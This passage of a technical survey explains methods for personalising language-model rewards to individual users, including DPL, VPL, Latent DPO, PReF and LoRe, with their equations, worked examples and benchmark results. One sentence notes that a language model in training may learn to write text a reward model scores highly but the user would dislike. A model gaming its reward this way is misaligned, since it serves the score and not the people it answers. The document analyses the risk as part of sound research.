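VPL's main rival in the experiments was distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in the paper that proved the Borda count result. DPL also replaces a single reward with a distribution, but the distribution belongs to the response and not to the user. One version gives each response $y$ a mean score $\mu(y)$ and a spread $\sigma(y)$, and trains them with the loss

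$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_w) - \mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y_w)^2 + \sigma(y_l)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Another version assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced scores, which allows for a distribution with two peaks.

The spread can show where a dataset contains conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise this with

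$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness choices and 0.53 for the two combined, although DPL had no information about which instruction the annotators had followed.

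Developers can use the spread of DPL's scores to rank responses more cautiously. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the bottom 1% of DPL's distribution, using the version with evenly spaced scores, the figure fell to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness dropped only from 68% to 66%.

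DPL cannot personalise its predictions because it takes no information about the user as input. In the 60/40 population, it can indicate that long answers divide people, but it predicts the same distribution for Ana and Ben. Its loss also treats the scores of the two responses as independent draws, so the model cannot represent that the people who like long answers are the ones who dislike short ones. A wide spread also does not prove that people disagree, because it can arise when individuals choose inconsistently, which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as another form of hidden context.

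### Pets and UltraFeedback-P

Poddar and colleagues found no large public dataset with clearly conflicting personal preferences, so they built two with simulated users.

For Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two types of user like birds best and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats. They therefore disagree on only one of the six possible pairings. The encoder receives one to four of a user's choices between dogs and cats, and one choice is enough to reveal the type.

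UltraFeedback-P starts from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 pairs of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. GPT-4 assigned the scores, as Kim and Kim note. Each simulated user cares about one of these qualities and always picks the response with the higher score on it. UF-P-2 has two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four qualities.

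For UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed or either was indifferent, which left about 4,000 pairs, or 6% of the original number. The users make opposite choices on each remaining pair, so a single reward model is always right for one user and wrong for the other, and must score about 50%. For UF-P-4, they removed pairs on which all four users agreed, as well as each user's ties, which left about 7,500 pairs per user. Two or three of the four users can still agree on a pair, so a single reward model can do slightly better than chance by predicting the majority's choice.

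The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly. The GPT-2 figures are averages of three training runs, and the Llama-2 figures come from one.

| Data | Language model | Single reward | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairings | GPT-2 | 94.92 | 95.00 | 100 |
| Pets, dogs against cats | GPT-2 | 63.27 | 70.62 | 100 |
| UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.84 | 49.57 | 74.75 |
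| UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.48 | 52.92 | 61.49 |
| UF-P-2 | Llama-2-7B | 47.17 | 49.51 | 76.41 |

VPL clearly extracts information about the user from a few choices. However, its lead of 25 to 29 points on UF-P-2 applies only to pairs on which users disagree, and the result does not show how often a chatbot would face such pairs. VPL also had up to eight labelled choices from each user, while the other methods had none. Poddar and colleagues did not try the more demanding comparison of giving a language model the same choices as text.

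The setup may also let the encoder identify a user's type without representing helpfulness or honesty. All the choices it receives come from a fixed pool of questions, 100 for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama-2-7B. With two types of user who always disagree, an encoder could memorise which answer to each question belongs to which type. The tests also included only types of user that were present in training. Poddar and colleagues compare the pool to a set of survey questions for new users and list the reliance on it as a limitation. They would prefer to learn from choices that come up naturally in conversation.

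### Wrong answers and identical users

People do not always answer consistently, so Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the labels that the trained encoder received at test time. VPL still outperformed the other methods with 25% of labels flipped, and longer lists of choices made it more robust. With half the labels flipped, the choices contained no information, and VPL did only as well as a single reward.

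The result with 25% of answers flipped is less impressive than it may seem. If there are two types and every question separates them, a simple majority vote over eight answers still finds the right type 93% of the time. With two answers the figure is 75%, which shows why longer lists help. Random flips are also probably an easy kind of error to correct. A person who misreads technical questions, for example, would keep making the same kind of mistake, and more answers would not average it out.

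Another check asked whether VPL does harm when there is nothing to personalise. On the choices of the honesty user alone, it scored 77.16%, compared with 77.04% for a single reward. This figure also gives a rough idea of why VPL managed only 61.49% on UF-P-4. If a model can reach 77% for one known type, much of the shortfall may come from failing to work out which of the four types a user belongs to. (The honesty user may of course be easier to predict than the others.)

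### From rewards to written answers

In the control tasks, Poddar and colleagues also trained policies with the personal rewards. They drew values of $z$ from the prior, used the reward model to score recorded movements for each value, and trained one policy that took $z$ as an input. For a new user, the encoder inferred $z$ from a few comparisons and passed it to the policy. In the maze, this policy reached users' preferred goals nearly as often as one that was given the goal. A single reward averaged the users' goals and led the agent to the wrong place. VPL also outperformed the other methods with 100 simulated users who ranked five places in a home where a robot might put a bowl.

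The language experiments trained reward models but did not use VPL's personal rewards to train a language model, so the accuracies in the table don't directly measure whether users would get better answers. Choosing correctly between two finished responses is easier than guiding a model that can write anything. During training, a language model may learn to write text that the reward model scores highly but the user would dislike, and a reward model that is wrong on a quarter of disputed pairs gives it many opportunities to do so.

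Two practical problems would also have come up. The control policies were small networks that could take $z$ alongside the agent's position, but a language model needs an adapter to receive it, and the paper doesn't propose one. Drawing $z$ from the prior also depends on the KL term, which keeps real users' vectors close to the prior. With $\lambda = 0$, the encoder may place users elsewhere, and the policy would then train on vectors that don't correspond to any real user.

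*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a language model that uses such a vector. The researchers simulated the preferences of 50 famous people by asking GPT-4 to choose the response each person would like best. A VPL-style encoder turned a persona's choices into a prefix for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers also trained a shared LoRA on all the personas' choices with a DPO loss, without using VPL's reward model.

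The test was whether the model gave a higher probability to the preferred response. It did well on questions specific to each persona and poorly on questions that personas with opposing views had in common, such as those about politics or diet. The success on specific questions is weak evidence of personalisation, because Tang and colleagues found that a model trained for one persona also improved on other personas' specific questions. They suspect that the poor results on shared questions come from the embeddings, which can place "I like lamp" and "I don't like lamp" close together.

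## Separating preferences from text generation, December 2024

VPL left open how to carry a user vector into a language model and how to keep such vectors in a region that the model has learned to use. *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) offers a design that addresses both problems. The paper came out in December 2024 and appeared the following month at COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

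The usual way of fitting a model to many preferences repeats a lot of work. A developer who trains one LoRA for cheerful answers and another for gloomy ones runs the whole language model over training data both times, and each LoRA separately learns how mood shows in text. Zhang and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, CLaP, which is shared across preferences, the model learns to vary its responses according to a vector of 32 numbers. The second, Latent DPO, trains only a small network to work out which vectors suit a particular preference.

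### A vector that describes a response

CLaP turns the base model into a conditional variational autoencoder, which is a variational autoencoder that also takes the prompt $x$ as input. The latent variable $z$ summarises a single response $y$, whereas in VPL it summarised a person's choices. An answer to a question about a hotel might be warm or cold, long or short, and $z$ can record such differences without anyone naming them in advance. No single number in $z$ has to correspond to any one of these differences.

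The encoder $q(z|x,y)$ consists of the base model's first two layers with a small output head on top. It takes a response and returns a mean and a spread for each of the 32 numbers. Two layers are a small part of a large model (Llama3-8B, the largest model in the paper, has 32), so the encoder needs little compute.

The adapter then turns $z$ into entries for the key-value cache, and the base model attends to these entries as if they were earlier text. Prefix-tuning also adds entries to this cache, but a trained prefix is the same for every request, whereas this adapter computes new entries for every $z$. If it fills one cache entry at every layer of Llama3-8B, it has to produce 65,536 numbers from the 32 in $z$. It can do this because most of the detail is stored in its own weights, which all preferences share.

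When the model is in use, there is no response to encode yet, so Latent DPO trains a personal encoder for each preference that computes $z$ from the prompt. The encoder's weights therefore represent the person, and $z$ can vary between prompts. A personal encoder could produce a terse style for programming questions and a fuller one for medical questions, as version B of PAL could.

### Getting the model to use the vector

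The main term in CLaP's training objective is the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x,y)}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big].$$

The encoder reads a response, and the base model has to reproduce that response from the prompt and $z$. The loss falls if $z$ contains information that helps the model do this.

However, a good language model needs little information from $z$. Once it has generated "The food was wonderful and", it can continue the favourable review without $z$. The vector helps mainly with the opening words and with whatever the preceding text leaves open, so the model can predict the text almost as well without using it, which leads to posterior collapse. The usual KL term makes collapse more likely because it penalises the differences between responses that a useful vector must record.

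CLaP replaces the usual term with one from Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, whose five authors all worked on the later paper too. It starts from a known identity. For $N$ responses, leaving the prompts out of the notation,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|y_n)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + I(n; z),$$

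where $\bar q$ is the average of the $N$ distributions. The left side is the usual penalty. On the right, $I(n;z)$ is the mutual information between $z$ and the identity of the response, which is exactly what a useful vector should have. The new term drops the charge for information and keeps only the charge for a mismatch between $\bar q$ and the prior. The name comes from the density gap, $\log\big(\bar q(z)/p(z)\big)$, which measures the mismatch at a single point. Averaging the gap over points drawn from $\bar q$ gives the KL divergence between $\bar q$ and the prior.

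Suppose $z$ has one dimension and the encoder maps two responses to the normal distributions $N(1,1)$ and $N(-1,1)$, with a prior of $N(0,1)$. The usual penalty is 0.50 per response. About 0.34 of that comes from distinguishing the two responses, and the other 0.16 comes from the mismatch between their pooled distribution and the prior. With the density-gap term, the penalty is only the 0.16.

A developer could also prevent collapse by giving the usual KL term a smaller weight, but this leads to the "hole problem". The encoder is less constrained in where it places responses, so some regions that are likely under the prior contain no vectors from training, and a decoder given a $z$ from such a hole may write garbled text. In their 2022 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that methods which avoided collapse by weakening or restricting the KL term did produce holes. VPL's main language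 models, which set the weight to 0, are an extreme case. Latent DPO needs a space without holes because it searches for good values of $z$ and relies on the base model to turn them into text.

Pooling over the entire dataset at every training step would take too long, so the method pools the responses in the current batch. This caps the information that the term can protect at the logarithm of the batch size. With 32 responses the cap is 5 bits, which is enough to tell them apart from each other but not from the rest of the dataset. The 2022 paper reports that most dimensions of $z$ still carried little information under this version, so it applied the term to each dimension separately.

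CLaP also has a contrastive term, which trains the model to distinguish matching pairs of a response and a $z$ from mismatched ones. A model that ignores $z$ cannot do this, so the term directly penalises collapse.

### From preferred responses to preferred vectors

After CLaP, changing $z$ changes what the model writes. It remains to find the values of $z$ that a given person would like, and the only evidence is that person's choices between finished responses. A natural definition of the reward for a vector is the average reward of the responses that the model writes with it:

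$$r(x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x,z)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Computing this directly would mean generating many responses for every candidate $z$ and asking the person, or a reward model, to score each of them. Importance weighting avoids the generation. It estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another, by counting each sample more or less heavily according to how much likelier it is under the distribution of interest. If the responses come from the model without a chosen $z$, the formula is

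$$r(x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x)}\left[\frac{p(y|x,z)}{p(y|x)}\, r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y|x)}\left[\frac{p(z|x,y)}{p(z|x)}\, r(x,y)\right].$$

The second step uses Bayes' rule to exchange the probability of the response given $z$, which the large model would have to compute, for the probability of the vector $z$ given the response. CLaP's two-layer encoder was trained to estimate the latter, so $q(z|x,y)$ can replace $p(z|x,y)$.

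A preference pair supplies two responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$. Write $q_w$ for $q(z|x,y_w)$ and $q_l$ for $q(z|x,y_l)$, and let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the two unknown rewards. Scaling the weights so that they add up to one removes $p(z|x)$, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat r(x,z) = \frac{q_w r_w + q_l r_l}{q_w + q_l} = r_l + (r_w - r_l)\,\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho(z) = \frac{q(z|x,y_w)}{q(z|x,y_l)}.$$

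The person chose $y_w$, so $r_w - r_l$ is positive and the estimate rises whenever $\rho$ rises. Ranking two candidate vectors therefore only requires comparing their ratios. It doesn't require knowing the rewards or training a reward model.

With the two distributions from the earlier example, $N(1,1)$ for the chosen response and $N(-1,1)$ for the rejected one, the ratio is

$$\rho(z) = \frac{e^{-(z-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(z+1)^2/2}} = e^{2z}.$$

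For $z = 0.5$ this gives 2.72, and for $z = -0.3$ it gives 0.55, so $z = 0.5$ ranks above $z = -0.3$. If the chosen response is worth 1 and the rejected one 0, the estimated rewards are 0.73 and 0.35, respectively.

Two responses are very few for an estimate of this kind. Because the estimate blends only $r_w$ and $r_l$, it can never exceed the reward of the chosen response, even for a vector that would produce something much better. In the example, the ratio $e^{2z}$ keeps growing with $z$, so $z = 10$ ranks far above $z = 1$, although the encoder assigns 10 an extremely low probability for either response. This happens because the ratio measures which of the two responses a vector resembles more, not whether it closely resembles the better one.

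The derivation also assumes that the model itself generated both responses. If people or other models wrote them, the weights are off by an unknown amount. The ranking may still be good, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

### Training a personal encoder

Latent DPO applies the DPO loss to vectors instead of texts. Let $\pi_u(z|x)$ be the personal encoder, which returns a bell curve over $z$ for each prompt, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z|x)$ be a reference distribution that stays fixed. One round of training goes as follows:

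1. Take a preference pair and run CLaP's encoder on both responses, to get $q(z|x,y_w)$ and $q(z|x,y_l)$.
2. Draw two candidate vectors.
3. Compute $\rho$ for each candidate, and call the one with the higher ratio $z_w$ and the other $z_l$.
4. Adjust the personal encoder to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_u(z_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_u(z_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_l|x)}\right).$$

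None of these steps uses the full language model, which takes up most of the time in ordinary DPO. Only the personal encoder is trained, while the base model, CLaP's encoder and the adapter stay fixed. To answer a request after training, the system runs the personal encoder on the prompt, passes the resulting $z$ through the adapter and generates the response with the base model.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the personal encoder and the reference both start at $N(0,1)$, and training changes only the encoder's mean $m$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $\beta m (z_w - z_l)$. With the candidates 0.5 and $-0.3$ this is $0.8\beta m$, so the update raises $m$, moving the encoder towards vectors like that of the chosen response. Because the larger $z$ is always preferred in this example, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, and training never stops raising it. With real data,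 different pairs push the encoder in different directions, so it eventually settles. For a preference that almost every pair supports, though, the length of training and the value of $\beta$ may determine how far the encoder moves, and the base model has rarely seen vectors far from the prior.

When the vector has 32 numbers and all spreads are 1, $\log\rho$ grows in the direction from the rejected response's mean to the chosen response's mean. Two responses usually differ in many ways, though, and the person may care about only one of them. Suppose the chosen response is ahead by 1 in the direction that matters and differs by 1, up or down at random, in each of the other 31. The difference within a single pair is then mostly accidental. Averaging over $n$ pairs leaves the real difference at 1 and shrinks the accidental part to a length of $\sqrt{31/n}$. After ten pairs it is 1.8, still longer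 than the real difference. After 50,000 pairs it is 0.025, which is negligible. The personal encoder probably needs more data than this average does, because it must learn a suitable $z$ for every kind of prompt.

### Results on three tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of preference: the sentiment of a text, the intention behind a dialogue reply (such as asking or informing), and response styles, for which an automatic judge defined what counted as preferred. The base models included GPT-2 and GPT-J. The baselines were parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, which train a small set of added weights for each preference. Of these, DPO with LoRA came closest in performance. The table gives average scores, and higher is better.

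| Preferences | DPO with LoRA | Latent DPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiments | 80.8 | 83.3 | 2.5 |
| Dialogue intentions | 62.0 | 63.4 | 1.4 |
| Judge-defined styles | 55.1 | 56.0 | 0.9 |

Latent DPO came out ahead on all three and needed 80 to 90% less training time for each new preference. Its leads are modest, largest on sentiment and smallest on style. But a small lead, or even a tie, is enough to support the paper's main claim that the faster-training method is at least as good.

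It is mildly surprising that 32 numbers can match a LoRA, which can alter the model in far more ways. One likely reason is that the preferences are simple. A single number can nearly describe a text's sentiment, and CLaP has already learned how to vary it, so the personal encoder has little left to learn. A LoRA trained with DPO can also change much else, including features that happen to distinguish chosen from rejected responses in the training data but are unrelated to the preference.

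Because automatic measures can be wrong, Zhang and colleagues added a human check on 688 cases. A check of that size can expose an automatic judge that disagrees badly with human readers, but it cannot settle the differences in the table. A percentage near 50 based on 688 cases has a margin of error of almost 4 points, which is larger than any of the three leads. The people doing the check also could not tell whether the model had satisfied its user, because the test had no real user and only specified an attribute that the text should have.

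### When the shared stage pays for itself

Latent DPO is cheap for each preference because CLaP has done the expensive part in advance. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many preferences there are to serve. The Llama3-8B run gives the necessary figures. With DPO and LoRA, the shared preparation took 2.06 hours and each preference another 4.27. With CLaP and Latent DPO, the shared part took 26.22 hours and each preference 0.63. For $n$ preferences, the new method is faster overall if

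$$26.22 + 0.63n < 2.06 + 4.27n, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad n > \frac{24.16}{3.64} \approx 6.6.$$

It therefore pays off from the seventh preference.

| Number of preferences | DPO with LoRA, hours | CLaP and Latent DPO, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 26.9 |
| 6 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| 7 | 32.0 | 30.6 |
| 100 | 429.1 | 89.2 |

For a single preference, the new method takes over four times as long. For 100 preferences it saves 79% of the time, and with more the saving approaches the 85% it achieves on each additional preference. The break-even point of seven preferences is low for any service that intends to personalise.

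Training time still grows with every user. At 0.63 hours each, 1,024 users would need 27 days of training on the same hardware, and a million users would need 72 years, compared with 487 years for LoRA. A large service would have to spread either workload over a great many machines. VPL and Profile-to-PEFT avoid this problem because they compute what a new user needs in a single pass.

These times also come from training on 50,000 or more preference pairs for each preference, far more than real users supply. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training on a user's 50 pairs would take at most about 15 seconds with LoRA and 2 seconds with Latent DPO. The saving falls to about 13 seconds per user, so a developer would need over 6,600 users to make up for the extra day of shared training. In practice, the developer would train on such a small set several times, which would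 lower that number. With so little data, the more pressing issue is whether either method would learn anything useful.

### Who the individuals were

The individual preferences in the paper's title are sentiments, dialogue intentions and styles, all properties of text that somebody defined in advance. The method resembles *Personalized Soups* in this, which trained one model for each of six named preferences. Latent DPO needs much less compute for each preference and can learn it from a set of labelled pairs, so nobody has to describe it in words. However, the preferences tested are easy to describe, and a user today who wants cheerful answers can just ask for them.

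Real people's preferences differ from such attributes in ways that matter for this method. People care about several things at once, contradict themselves, and have tastes that depend on the subject. Above all, they don't supply 50,000 comparisons, which would take nearly 14 years at ten choices a day.

Latent DPO has no way to make up for missing data. A personal encoder takes only the prompt as input, so it can learn about its user only through training. VPL's encoder also takes a list of the user's choices, so it can apply what it has learned from earlier users to a new one. With Latent DPO, a thousand people with the same taste would each have to train an encoder from scratch, because the description their encoders share covers how responses differ but not how people do. A developcould reduce this problem by training encoders for a few dozen common tastes and matching each new user to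 the nearest, but that would bring back the limits of PAL's prototypes.

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers from the main archive of computational linguistics, published between 2022 and 2025, on socially desirable behaviour in language technology. About 25 of them treat alignment as fitting a model to particular users, intentions or contexts. Papers across the whole collection often left unclear which people the work was meant to serve, and seldom justified their choices with a theory of what people value. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers who use labels or annotations as proxies explain the substitution and its limits, and state whose judgements the data represent. By that standard, the results above are evidence about controlling attributes of text, and they support a claim about individual people only if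 a person's taste behaves like one of those attributes.

Separating the two stages doesn't depend on where the preference labels come from, and the training-time figures would be much the same if a real person had supplied the 50,000 pairs. But the tests don't show how quickly quality falls as the number of pairs drops to what a person might plausibly give. Testing with 10, 100 and 1,000 pairs would reveal more about personalisation than testing another attribute.

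### What the vector can change

In the GPT-2 and GPT-J runs, CLaP trained the whole base model for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, alongside the encoder and the adapter. The base model stayed frozen throughout only in the Llama3-8B run. If adding personalisation to a model already in service requires changing the base model, the operator must check again that it still performs as before on everything else, and users without a personal encoder may notice the change too. A frozen model behaves exactly as it did before when the extra cache entries are absent.

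Whether the base model was frozen also affects how to interpret the scores in the table. A model trained together with its adapter could adjust its weights to use $z$, whereas a frozen model must process the new cache entries with its existing attention patterns, and the adapter alone must learn which entries produce which effects. The Llama3-8B run, which used a frozen model, is therefore the better guide to how the method would work with a large model that many people share. The GPT-2 and GPT-J figures show what is possible when the model is trained too.

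Zhang and colleagues concede that CLaP may not be able to produce large shifts in behaviour. It learns $z$ from the differences between responses in its training data, so $z$ can describe only the kinds of variation that occur there. For example, some direction in $z$ probably separates polite replies from blunt ones if the data contain both. But if no response is in verse, the personal encoder cannot find a vector that produces verse, however many times a user who loves it chooses between responses. Preferences that require new knowledge or skills are even harder to meet. A LoRA is less restricted because it changes the model's weights for each preference and can, with enough data, teach the model something that the shared stage never covered.

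How much this matters depends on what people want from personalisation. A vector that can only select among ways of answering that the model has already learned would suit Gârbacea's proposal to personalise style but not facts or safety. On that view, the restriction is partly a safeguard, though not a guarantee, since harmful variation in the shared training data would also be encoded in $z$.

### Related designs since 2025

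Other researchers have since combined a learned latent space with preference training in ways that show which parts of the design are optional. *Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses discrete codes instead of continuous numbers to represent the unstated factors behind people's judgements, which may conflict across tasks and populations, and how those factors combine. The network that writes the text shares its main body with the networks that handle the codes. The method therefore doesn't separate preferences from text generation as fully as Zhang and colleagues set out to, and it has no small, separate part to train for each person.

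*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) is a closer relative. It describes a system for conversational agents that handle images and text, with three networks whose roles match those in Latent DPO. The first takes the text including the next token and infers a latent action, a number from a fixed list, that accounts for that token. CLaP's encoder has the same role, and it too is given the answer in advance. The second network generates the next token from the text so far and the latent action, as the base model and adapter do. The third picks the action using only the text so far, like a personal encoder that is given only the prompt. Reinforcement learning then improves the choice of actions while the list stays the same.

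The main difference is that the agent picks a new action for every token, whereas Latent DPO picks one $z$ for the entire response. Choosing at every token allows much finer control, for instance over a reply that starts gently and ends firmly. It also makes learning harder, because a person's verdict on a 200-token reply has to be divided among 200 actions. With one $z$ per response, each verdict applies to a single decision, which suits data in which people choose between whole responses.

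*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentPersonal, a method that avoids Latent DPO's greatest weakness, the need for a new training run and a lot of data for every person. The paper's survey of earlier personalisation methods doesn't mention Latent DPO. Like Latent DPO, LatentPersonal compresses preferences into a small latent vector that steers a shared model, here by rescaling the inner dimensions of a LoRA. But its encoder takes a few examples from the user as input, so a new user needs no new training run. During training, the system splits each user's examples in two, infers the vector $z$ from one part and trains the model to reproduce the other.

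The two systems also treat the KL term in opposite ways. LatentPersonal deliberately keeps the usual penalty on the information that $z$ carries. Its $z$ describes a person, and much of what the encoder reads is irrelevant to that. A user's three examples may all concern cooking, but the vector should capture how the user likes questions answered, not the topic. The penalty pushes such details out. In CLaP, $z$ describes a response, and the model needs the details to reproduce it, so the same penalty makes collapse more likely.

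Chen and colleagues report that, on three personalisation datasets, LatentPersonal does especially well with one example per user and stays competitive with more. They suggest that this is because a pretrained model can already produce most of the behaviour people want and only needs to be steered towards it. In support, they show that a frozen model improves substantially when its prompt includes a short description of the user's preferences, written by a person who has read the user's past interactions. The same idea would explain why 32 numbers work well in Latent DPO.

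Each LatentPersonal example consists of a request and the response that suits the user, so the system is trained directly on good answers. A preference pair, by contrast, shows only that one response was better than another, and both may be far from what the person wanted.

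## Personal rewards as weighted sums, and how they steer a frozen model, 2025 to 2026

One choice between two responses gives at most one bit of information about the person who made it, so ten choices provide very little information for estimating a vector of 512 or 1,024 numbers like VPL's. In spring 2025, two papers proposed describing each person by a handful of weights instead. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF in March, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method in April. Both methods assume that people judge responses by the same few qualities and differ only in how much each quality matters to them.

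### A reward with a few weights

In PReF, the reward of user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{uj}\,\phi_j(x,y) = \lambda_u^\top \phi(x,y).$$

A network shared by all users takes a prompt $x$ and response $y$ and returns $J$ base rewards $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_J$. User $u$'s reward is the sum of these base rewards, weighted by the user vector $\lambda_u$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda_u^\top d)$, where $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$.

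Suppose there are two base rewards, one that increases with detail and one that increases with formality. A user with weights $(0.8, -0.5)$ likes detail and dislikes formality. If the first of two responses scores higher by 1 on detail and by 0.4 on formality, the user's reward for it is higher by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, and the user picks it with probability $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%. A user with the weights swapped, $(-0.5, 0.8)$, picks it 46% of the time.

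A weighted sum may look too crude for someone who wants a medium-length answer, but it can reproduce PAL's ideal points. If a user's reward for length $\ell$ is $-(\ell - a)^2$, with the ideal at $a$, then

$$-(\ell - a)^2 = -\ell^2 + 2a\ell - a^2.$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of two base rewards, $\ell^2$ and $\ell$, with weights $-1$ and $2a$. A weighted sum is limited by its base rewards, since no choice of weights can express a preference for something the base rewards don't measure.

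### Learning the base rewards from a table of choices

Nobody names the base rewards in advance. To find them, Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the training data as a table $A$, with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and a 1 wherever the user chose the first response. The model of this table is

$$A \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(P), \qquad P = \sigma(\Lambda^\top \Phi),$$

where $\Lambda$ holds every user's weights and $\Phi$ holds the differences in base rewards for every pair. This is matrix factorisation, which recommender systems have long used to predict film ratings. With 84 users, 100 pairs and eight base rewards, the table has 8,400 entries and the two factors together have 1,472. Because a network produces $\Phi$ from the text, the model can also score responses that are not in the table.

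Learning the weights and the base rewards together is unstable because the predictions depend only on their product. The loss has many local minima, so two runs from different random starts can end up with different base rewards. If the weights and base rewards both start near zero, they get weak gradients, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. Multiplying all the weights by ten while dividing the base rewards by ten changes no prediction, so their values can drift to extreme sizes.

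Shenfeld and colleagues get better starting values by using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the closest approximation to a table by a product of two thin ones. They treat the observed zeros and ones as a noisy copy of $P$, apply SVD, and split the result into starting values for $\Lambda$ and $\Phi$. They then train the network to reproduce that $\Phi$ and adjust everything together to fit the choices. They also add an L2 penalty on the sum of the squared user weights. Strictly, this penalty does not settle the scale, because shrinking the weights and enlarging the base rewards to match would always reduce it, but it evidently helps in a training run of limited length. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the results varied more without the SVD start or without the penalty.

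The method needs many people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets provide. In PRISM, each participant had their own conversations, so there was no overlap. The team therefore had GPT-4o play the participants from their written profiles, with 50 simulated users for each of 2,262 prompts. This produced about 110,000 choices, covering 3% of all possible user-prompt combinations. For a second dataset, Attributes, GPT-4o played 84 users with two traits each, such as verbose and informal, drawn from seven pairs of opposites.

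### Fitting a new user and choosing the questions

With the base rewards fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression. If $d_s$ is the chosen response's base rewards minus the rejected one's for question $s$, the weights maximise

$$\sum_{s} \log \sigma(\lambda^\top d_s) - \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2.$$

This function has a single peak, which avoids the earlier instability. The penalty also reduces the overconfidence that PAL showed after one choice. With one base reward, one choice and a reward difference of 1, the best weight without a penalty is infinite, and the model predicts the same choice with certainty. With $\beta = 1$, the best weight is 0.40 and the prediction is 60%. With a penalty fifty times weaker, the prediction is 94%, so the penalty's strength matters a good deal when there are few answers. The penalty is equivalent to a bell-curve prior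 on the weights, much like the prior in a variational autoencoder.

PReF selects each question in the light of the answers so far, whereas VPL's questionnaire is the same for everybody. It keeps a matrix that records how much the answers have revealed in each direction:

$$H = \beta I + \sum_s \sigma'(\lambda^\top d_s)\, d_s d_s^\top.$$

Here $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, which is largest when the model gives both options in a pair an equal chance of being preferred. The uncertainty about a candidate pair with difference $d$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$, and the system requests a comparison for the pair with the highest uncertainty.

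Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a user has answered four questions about pairs that differed by 1 in detail but not in formality. If the model gave each answer about a 50% chance, each added 0.25 to the entry for detail, raising it from 1 to 2, while the entry for formality stayed at 1. The uncertainty is now 0.71 for another pair of the same kind and 1 for a pair that differs by 1 in formality, so the next question uses a pair that differs in formality. If the model had already been 95% sure of each answer, the four answers would have added only 0.19 in total. In the team's tests, 15 questions chosen this way were more useful than 40 random ones.

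### LoRe's blended weights

LoRe uses the same weighted sum but requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Its base rewards are also simpler. A pretrained reward model turns a prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and each base reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, so each one adds only 4,096 trained parameters. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 base rewards and chose the number using held-out data.

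The simplex rules out the user with weights $(0.8, -0.5)$. To serve people who dislike formality, LoRe needs another base reward that rises with informality. But the simplex restriction also limits the problem of rewards on different scales, because no user's reward gap can exceed the largest gap among the base rewards. It does not prevent overconfidence, because after a single choice the best fit puts all the weight on the base reward that most strongly favours the chosen response, and LoRe has no penalty against this.

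The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of users who were not in the training data. All four methods used the same 4,096 numbers, and the figures are averages over 20 random splits of the users.

| Data | Choices from each new user | Single reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
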